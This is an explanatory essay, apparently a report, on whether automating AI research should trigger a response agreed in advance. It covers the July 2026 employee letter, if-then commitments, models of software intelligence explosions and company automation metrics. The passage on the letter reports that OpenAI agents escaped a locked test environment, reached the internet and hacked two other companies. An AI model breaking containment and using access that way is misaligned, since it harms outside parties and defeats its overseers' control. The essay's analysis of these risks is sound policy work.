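# Should the automation of AI research trigger a response agreed in advance? The arguments on both sides

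## The question and the terms it uses

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI by writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next, partly or fully in place of people. Frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general AI models, already give their own systems a large part of this work. Some researchers think further automation could cause an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Governments would then have very little time to decide how to respond. One proposal is for governments and companies to agree in advance on a response that would take effect if automation crosses a stated threshold. Critics reply that nobody yet knows enough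 to choose either the threshold or the response.

### How companies build a model, and what automating the work means

The models in question are mostly large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, or parameters, which are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the network, and a program changes the parameters slightly at each pass so that the network predicts text better. The blogger leerob, in *Understanding AI*, compares this to a loop in a computer program that repeats many times. Later training includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns to follow instructions from many examples of tasks and correct responses, according to a primer from Harvard's Belfer Center. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can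 check the answer, the model also attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

Much of the work happens before and after the training run. Researchers propose an idea, such as a change to the network's design or a cheaper way to train it. Engineers code it and test it in small experiments, because a failed full-scale run wastes months of expensive hardware time. Ideas that work in these experiments go into a larger run. Evaluators then measure what the finished model can do and whether it behaves safely, and their results influence what the researchers try next. Every step uses compute, meaning the computing hardware and processing time that companies need to train, test and run AI systems. The work also requires several kinds of specialist. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon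 escape human control?* lists data scientists who work on theory, coders who put it into practice, systems engineers who make small prototypes run at production scale, people who find or generate training data, and safety teams who check the result.

Automation can take over this work piece by piece. An engineer who has a model write a test script has automated one small step. A company would have automated all of it if it gave an AI system a computing budget and got back a stronger model without anyone choosing the experiments or judging the results. The industry is between these two points. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.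 *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Some steps are harder to automate than others. Forecasters usually separate software engineering, which covers writing the code for experiments and training runs, from "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth trying. Other jobs have little to do with either. The Hindustan Times article gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised. A company could therefore automate nearly all its coding and still depend on people at several points.

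Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The term causes confusion because people use it for very different amounts of automation. The AI Security Institute applies it to the full version, in which no human needs to intervene. Some companies apply it to any contribution AI makes to improving models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that this looser kind of self-improvement has gone on for years, since people already use one generation of models to write code for the next. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be true only in the looser sense.

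A feedback loop may also run slowly, or bring a smaller gain with each round, and so never become an explosion. The claim that it would explode goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task "could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI experts in which all but two said that automating AI research could lead to such an explosion. The group was small, and they said only that an explosion was possible, but the result helps to explain why people inside the companies began to ask for plans.

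### The letter of July 2026

The question reached Washington in the summer of 2026. In early June Anthropic, the developer of Claude, called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. On 21 July its competitor OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. A week later employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

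A copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) on the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but they were a modest share of the workforce. A count by Andrew Trask from the day of publication, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts them at about 10 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. These figures are rough because the headcounts came from LinkedIn. The letter is good evidence of what many senior researchers think but poor evidence of the typical employee's view.

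The signatories say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They argue that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but that there is a real risk of capabilities running ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, so society may need "the option to buy time". They add that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, which need not mean stopping.

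In July 2026, the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. Their text does not set a level of automation at which a slowdown should start, name a body to decide whether AI has reached it, or describe what would happen next. Some press coverage missed this. Gold (2026), writing for CNN, quoted the passage about an option to buy time, but the article's headline was *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Fortune (2026) more accurately described tools to slow development if it ever becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

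The letter's restraint was useful because, as thezvi observes, people could sign whether or not they thought the evidence already justified intervening, and without endorsing a particular view of the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it as companies. But the restraint also made the letter vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that advanced AI may well destroy humanity, complained that the wording played down the danger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, objected that the letter offers no specific justification for its assertions and that "pacing" could cover many different policies.

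IFP divided the letter's argument into three claims:

- Frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI research and development.
- The automation of AI research would bring serious dangers with it.
- Creating an option to pace development is a sound answer to these dangers.

The division is useful, but its first claim is stronger than the original. The signatories wrote that the companies "believe they could be close" to automating AI research, and IFP added the word "fully". Someone who doubts that full automation is near can still accept the sentence in the letter. The last claim concerns an option, so even if all three claims are true, it doesn't follow that anyone should promise today to use that option.

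### Acting, committing and preparing

Much of the public argument runs together three positions, which call for different evidence.

One option is to act now. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, takes this view in lectures of November 2026, which appear in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He thinks developers should probably slow down already, until the security, governance and risk management are in place to let them slow down later, when it matters most. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety also cited urgency in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the companies to work together and described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who argues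 for acting now has to show that the danger is already large enough to justify the drawbacks.

Another position is a pre-committed response, in which a company or government binds itself in advance to take a certain action if a certain event occurs. The usual form is an if-then commitment: "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place or work stops". In an invented example, a company might promise that once its AI systems complete whole research projects without human review, it will move half of its research compute to safety work until an outside auditor approves its monitoring. The threshold is the level of automation named in the promise. The trigger is the finding that the company has crossed it, and somebody has to make that finding. The company doesn't have to slow down when it makes the promise, but it gives up some of its freedom to decide later.

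A threshold is a commitment only if it specifies a response. At the end of November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports this principle and several guardrails he wants alongside it, but no action that would follow if a developer crossed the line.

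The remaining position is to prepare without committing, which leaves a government free never to respond. Preparation means putting in place the information, tools and plans that a response would need, such as reports from companies on how much of their research AI does, officials who can interpret them, and tested methods for checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, said in a statement quoted by thezvi that he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to lower the rate of AI development, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for how to do it. Someone with that view can support planning but reject both a slowdown today, because the need for one is unproven, and a binding promise, because it would settle in advance whether and when to slow down. In the IFP report *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan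 and colleagues want the government to write guidelines for a period of very rapid progress. They say that present automation does not lead them to call for such measures now, and that they are not asking anyone to commit to a particular set. They are also not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

A company or government can prepare without committing to a response, but it cannot honour a promise about a threshold it cannot measure, so a commitment is of little use without preparation.

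### The case for a pre-committed response

The argument for committing in advance is more demanding than the letter's. It needs five premises:

1. Automating AI research could greatly accelerate AI progress.
2. Automation on that scale is near enough to matter for decisions now.
3. The acceleration would bring serious harm that normal policymaking could not handle in time.
4. Committing early to a response beats deciding on one later.
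5. A usable trigger and a tolerable response exist.

The premise about acceleration is a claim about mechanism, namely that a growing automated workforce would more than offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements. The premise about nearness depends on measurement and forecasting, and a person can think an intelligence explosion is possible but not expect it until 2050. The premise about harm combines two claims, that fast progress is dangerous and that institutions are too slow to keep up with it, and either could be true without the other.

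The last two premises distinguish committing to a response from preparing one. A government that decides later will know more, so advocates of commitment have to explain what the government would lose by waiting. The trigger can also fail, either by setting off the response when there is no danger or by missing a real danger until it is too late to respond in time. A threshold low enough to rule out missed triggers will tend to produce false alarms, and the number that is tolerable depends on how much harm or expense the response causes.

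The case needs all five premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33 per cent. The proposal could still be justified, because a precaution with small downsides can be worth taking against an unlikely disaster, but confidence in one or two premises is not enough to establish the case. The following sections examine each premise in turn.

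## Why automated research could make AI progress accelerate, and what could prevent it

Automation could greatly accelerate AI progress, the argument goes, because AI systems can themselves do AI research. A company that makes its systems cheaper to run, or better at research, gets a larger or more skilled workforce to work on the next improvement, whereas a drug company that finds a better medicine does not get more chemists. Progress would accelerate if the AI workforce grew faster than the remaining problems got harder, and if the research did not run short of anything else it needed.

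### The software feedback loop

In this debate "software" covers everything that improves an AI system apart from the hardware it runs on, including the design of the network, the training method, the data and the tools around the finished model. Software can improve in efficiency, so that a system does the same work with less compute, or in capability, so that it does things earlier systems could not do. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a loop that could run on software alone, with the amount of hardware fixed:

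1. A company trains an AI system that can do every task a human AI researcher does.
2. Training takes far more compute than running a single copy, so the company can use its training hardware to run a very large number of copies.
3. The copies look for better software, as human researchers do now.
4. Better software lets the same hardware run more copies, or more capable ones, and these look for the next improvement.

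The workforce in step 2 could be far larger than the thousands that frontier AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

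This estimate assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such system might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of human thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. They expect this inefficiency to shrink quickly, because they estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months.

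Hardware also has a feedback loop, since better chips run better chip-design tools, but it is slow. A new chip design reaches researchers only after years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use a better AI system in its research almost immediately. Most of the analysis is therefore about whether software alone would be enough, with hardware held fixed. In practice companies would keep buying chips, so Eth and Davidson consider an intelligence explosion more likely than the software-only analysis suggests.

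### When the loop speeds up

Eth and Davidson illustrate the dynamics with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. Later doublings need more papers, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The table compares a case in which each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last with a case in which it needs one and a half times as many.

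| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if the work triples | Months taken | Papers needed if the work grows by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. When the work triples, the workforce grows too slowly to keep up, and progress gradually slows to a halt. When the work grows by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. Between these cases, if each step needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, the doubled workforce still finishes it in two months, and progress continues at a steady rate.

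Economists have an equation for the same contest. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 in a theory of economic growth, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how it applies to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, measured for simplicity as efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and below 1 if they partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

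While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation the labour force consists of AI systems, so it equals the compute available to run them, C, multiplied by their efficiency: L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, the pace of software progress depends on the exponent of A. If the exponent is 1, software improves by the same percentage every month, which is exponential growth. If it is above 1, the monthly percentage rises, and if it is below 1, the percentage falls. The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra labour from better software outweighs the extra difficulty of improving it further.

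Researchers use "r" for two different quantities. Eth and Davidson, like Chan and colleagues, use it for returns to research effort, the ratio λ/β. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, for example, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but a reader who confuses them will get the speed wrong. From here on, r means the ratio.

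The equation also simplifies AI progress. When A measures efficiency, the loop produces more researchers of the same quality, so Ord calls it a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the automated researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Chan and colleagues extend the equation to capability gains by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

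### What past progress suggests about r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort behind it has grown. Ho and Whitfill did this for three subfields of AI research in a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

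Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress might speed up. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. The growth rate reaches ten times its present level after A has doubled about 8.5 times. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, because software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency about that often. Nine doublings, each 76 per cent as long as the last, add up to about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

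The example assumes that AI systems already do all the research, that neither compute nor data runs short, and that r stays the same while software quality rises several hundredfold. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. If the difference between λ and β were 0.1 instead of 0.39, a tenfold speed-up would take about five years. Software would also have to improve several billionfold in that time, and r would hardly stay constant for that long. The example is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that progress starts at today's pace. Eth and Davidson think the sheer number of AI systems doing research might cut the doubling time to a month or two at the outset, though they call this speculation.

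The estimated value of λ, 1.40, is another reason for caution. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas in the usual version of the equation λ is at most 1, because extra researchers get in each other's way. One possible explanation is that some of the gains attributed to researchers came from compute. Compute and the number of researchers grew together over the period the data cover, and Chan and colleagues warn that this probably pushes estimates of r upwards. Some software advances also help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when training compute is plentiful than when it is scarce.

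Other errors could push in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better tools around the model. Headcounts also leave out differences in ability, and a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the researchers named on published papers, which could bias the result either way. Their 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would slow down. Their essay's subtitle describes the debate's data and assumptions as "shakier than most people realize".

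Eth and Davidson reach a similar conclusion from more varied evidence. They cite an Epoch estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and estimates for other kinds of program from 0.8 (computer chess) to 3.5 (solvers for a type of logic problem). They raise their estimate to roughly 1 to 4 because efficiency measurements miss gains in capability and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware grew throughout the historical period and would not grow in a software-only loop. These adjustments are larger than the gap between the estimates and 1, and they rest mostly on judgement.

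### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

Taken literally, the equation predicts the impossible result that software quality becomes infinite within a finite time. In the worked example, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject believes this would happen, since the equation would stop matching reality first. He also shows that the infinite result comes from a particular simplification, and that removing it changes what an intelligence explosion would look like.

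The simplification is that every improvement feeds back into research instantly. A company actually has to finish an improvement, build it into a system and set that system to work before it can benefit. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, the loop completes only a finite number of turns by any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so software quality stays finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, as it would be if each turn added the square of the current level.

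Progress would reach a vertical asymptote, the point at which the curve shoots up to infinity, only if the time per generation shrank towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The whole infinite series is over in four years. If the doublings instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote. The size of each gain matters much less, because even small and shrinking gains are enough if they add up without limit.

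Ord thinks it very unlikely that the turns of the loop can become arbitrarily short. Some take seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the tools around itself, but these affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so their gains would soon run out. Better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would be faster than exponential while AI takes over the research and each turn gets shorter. Once the turns are as short as they can be, growth would settle into a steady exponential, much faster than today's. It would eventually level off as the software approaches some limit.

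No one knows where that limit lies. Eth and Davidson argue that it is unlikely to be just above human level. By common estimates, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI systems in 2025 used close to 10^26 in training. If brains can learn what they do with so much less computation, training methods may have a lot of room to improve. But rapid progress could still stop early. Ord notes that an optimal neural network might fall far short of the best possible program for the same hardware.

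His correction does not rule out very fast progress. If automation made progress ten times as fast and held it there, a decade's worth of AI development would happen every year without an explosion in the mathematical sense. The correction also makes an explosion harder to recognise while it is happening. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent is faster than exponential but need not lead to an asymptote. More generally, returns measured over a limited period cannot show how the curve will continue, because weak growth at one stage can be followed by stronger growth later.

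### Whether researchers can do without more compute

Experiments need compute, so if hardware is fixed, a company that adds a million AI researchers still has the same number of chips for testing their ideas. Epoch has argued that if researchers and compute are complements, meaning that each needs the other, a software-driven acceleration can last only until compute becomes the bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far one can replace the other. They express this as an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), and derive what an explosion would require in each case:

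- If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for compute, and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, more labour still helps, but only labour's share of the research effort counts, so λ times that share has to exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and an explosion can occur only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion too.

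To estimate σ, they used the fact that compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1. If that estimate is right, a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion.

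They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near frontier scale that each company could afford, because an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. The result reversed because, although the price of a unit of compute fell, the amount needed for a frontier-scale experiment grew so fast that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when something they cannot replace becomes more expensive.

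Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research. The paper does establish that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

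More efficient software does not automatically help with this. It reduces the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion, so if companies use the savings to train larger models, the relevant experiments grow too. A steady improvement in predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones would help. OpenAI forecast some properties of its 2023 model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, as Eth and Davidson note. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to make such predictions, however impressive, does not change the conditions for an explosion, so the automated researchers would have to keep getting better at it.

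Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to find other ways around the shortage of compute. A large workforce could fix flaws in an experiment's design before it starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and study every result in depth. It could also concentrate on methods that use little compute, such as better prompts and tools. These savings are plausible, but nobody knows how large they would be.

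Even a hard limit on compute might leave room for a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which labour and compute are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. Progress could not accelerate forever, but decades of it would still fit into a year. If σ were close to zero, the maximum would be roughly today's pace.

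Compute can also prevent an explosion in the middle case, where σ is exactly 1. According to an automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, allowing for compute this way, with compute responsible for about two thirds of research output, cuts effective returns about threefold, to below 1. A cut of that size would lower even their highest central estimate from 1.9 to about 0.6. Compute is therefore the strongest candidate for preventing an explosion outright, and experiments on how well small-scale results carry over to large models would do the most to settle whether it will.

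### Data and the tasks left to people

AI progress depends on data as well as better algorithms, and the supply of human writing is limited. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People also cannot easily write demonstrations for a system that already outperforms them. The main way around both problems is to train models on their own attempts at problems with checkable answers, as developers already do in mathematics and programming.

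In much of AI research, an AI system can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, feedback comes from slower and more expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data might therefore mainly make the loop's results uneven rather than stop it, producing systems that are superhuman at AI research but ordinary elsewhere. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited efficiency would not guarantee human-level performance in fields where no program can judge the quality of the output.

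The models described so far also assume that AI does all of the research. Until it does, the work that still needs people may determine the pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour among the possible bottlenecks. If AI can help with only some parts of the research and the number of people stays the same, each added AI system brings less benefit than the last.

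People can partly make up for this by moving to the work that remains. In an example from Eth and Davidson, once AI can do 95 per cent of the tasks, human researchers can put 20 times as much effort as before into the other 5 per cent. This works only if engineers who no longer write code can do the remaining jobs.

Much then depends on how quickly the human share of research tasks shrinks. In the growth model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1 per cent improvement in AI technology raises the productivity of automated researchers by some percentage and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by another. The first effect speeds up work that is already automated, and the second can ease the bottleneck created by work that isn't. However, the model leaves out compute shortages, so it cannot show that an explosion would overcome both the human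 bottleneck and a lack of compute.

Chan and colleagues also cite a July 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* It finds that automation can in principle produce explosive growth even though some tasks hold it back, provided that it advances fast enough in both software and hardware research. The result is limited because it depends partly on the slower hardware loop, and because the paper does not show that its conditions hold. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate, or on how much the rest of the work depends on them.

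### Training time and the limits of parallel work

A company cannot use a new model's full abilities until the training run ends. If each model can design a successor only somewhat better than itself, and each successor takes months to train, the cycle can repeat only a few times a year.

Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. After a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency, for example, a company could cut the training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a more powerful model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, the runs will never take more than 20 months in total, however many there are. At 75 per cent, the limit is eight months. Each generation would improve less, though, because efficiency used to save time isn't available for capability.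 In a toy model of Davidson's, the need for retraining multiplied the time from full automation to superhuman AI by between one and three.

Those calculations rely on the assumption that training runs can keep getting shorter indefinitely. Ord rejects this and expects training time to reach a minimum. Even if he is right, progress could still speed up dramatically, since a minimum of one week would allow about 50 generations a year. Companies could also improve an existing model repeatedly instead of training each one from scratch. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

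There is also a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress, because some problems have to be solved in order. If one experiment depends on the result of another, even a million researchers cannot run both at once. The exponent λ is meant to capture this, but it is a single number estimated in fields where research effort grew slowly. Chan and colleagues cite Philip Trammell's *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026) for the concern that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour. Economists have tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion would involve.

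AI systems have some advantages over human research teams. Copies of a system can share everything they know, and a system that has worked out a plan can copy itself to carry it out, so Eth and Davidson expect less duplicated work than among people. A company could also use better software to make each AI researcher think faster instead of running more of them. A system that did a month of thinking in a day would get through a series of problems sooner when each depends on the one before, but it would still have to wait for each experiment to finish.

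### Automation that only keeps up the present pace

The obstacles could also offset the gains from full automation, so that AI keeps improving at the same pace. Today's progress depends on inputs that grow every year. Eth and Davidson calculate that the compute used to train the most powerful systems has risen about fourfold a year since 2010, and the number of researchers has grown too. In fields from farming to drug development, steady progress has required more and more research labour. If the supply of chips, data or talented people grew more slowly, a rapidly expanding automated workforce might only make up the difference.

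In the simple model, steady growth after full automation requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that public reaction could still keep progress near that point, if people put up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removed them when it seemed too slow. They compare this to how governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the Covid pandemic.

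If r is somewhat below 1, progress could also continue at roughly today's pace for a while. Eth and Davidson work through an example in which r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after full automation. Each later doubling takes longer (41, 55, 74 and then 100 days), but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They regard this as comparable to today's annual improvement from software and hardware combined, which they very roughly estimate at 64-fold. The year's progress would start from systems that can already do all AI research, and it would continue even if developers stopped buying hardware at that point in order to pause development.

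In March 2025, Eth and Davidson reluctantly put the probability of a software explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming full automation, fixed hardware and no deliberate attempt to slow down. Later work on compute and generation time has not narrowed that range much. The estimate supports the claim that automation could greatly accelerate progress, which is all the case for a pre-committed response requires at this step. It does not justify planning as though an explosion were certain.

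## How much AI research is automated, and whether progress has sped up

The estimates of a software explosion start from full automation, and no company has disclosed reaching it. To judge how near it is, researchers ask how much of the work AI already does and whether models have begun to improve faster. They use three measurements, which news reports often run together:

- The share of work is the portion of coding or research that AI does.
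- The productivity gain is how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it.
- The pace of progress is how quickly new models improve on old ones.

### How AI can do most of the work and speed progress up only a little

Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and checking the results. If an AI system does the coding ten times as fast, a week's work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so she gets about 1.8 times as much done. Even if the coding took no time, she would get only twice as much done, because the other work would still take half a week. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

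The gain shrinks again between researchers' productivity and the pace of progress, because research also needs compute. If compute accounts for two thirds of research output and labour for one third, as in the middle case of the previous section, researchers who get 1.8 times as much done speed up software progress by a factor of 1.8^(1/3), or about 1.2. In this invented case, where AI does all the coding, models improve about 1.1 times as fast if better software supplies half of the improvement in each new model and larger training runs supply the other half at an unchanged rate.

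Under the same assumptions, doubling the overall pace would require software progress to triple, which would take 27 times as much research labour. A measured doubling could therefore mean that AI helps far more than in the example, that compute limits research less than assumed, or that something other than AI has changed.

### What the companies report about their own work

By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that they came out days after Anthropic filed to go public. The figures also measure the volume of code rather than its importance, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity.

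Anthropic has also reported how well its models do on tasks that resemble research. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These results measure what the models can do when a computer can check the answer, but not how much of Anthropic's research they do.

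In September the company published a measure aimed at that question, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It grades AI development work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports the definitions and the results for August 2026:

| Level | What the AI system does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
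|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involved | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large portions of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Does less than this, or nothing | Less than 10% |

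The AL3 row is the combined figure Anthropic gave for AL3 and AL4, more than 90 per cent, minus the AL4 share. The AL4 share rose very quickly, from below 1 per cent in February. But the index is a prototype, and Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages, so the result depends on what staff wrote down. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The quarter of the work that Claude leads also may not be the part that determines how fast models improve.

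In *Research acceleration*, a post of September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition covers what the system can do, but not how much of OpenAI's research it does or whether OpenAI's models now improve faster. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

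### What researchers gain

Most productivity figures are staff's own estimates. Anthropic's employees reported about a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. By October 2026, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated their own gain at about 12-fold in informal Slack polls, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

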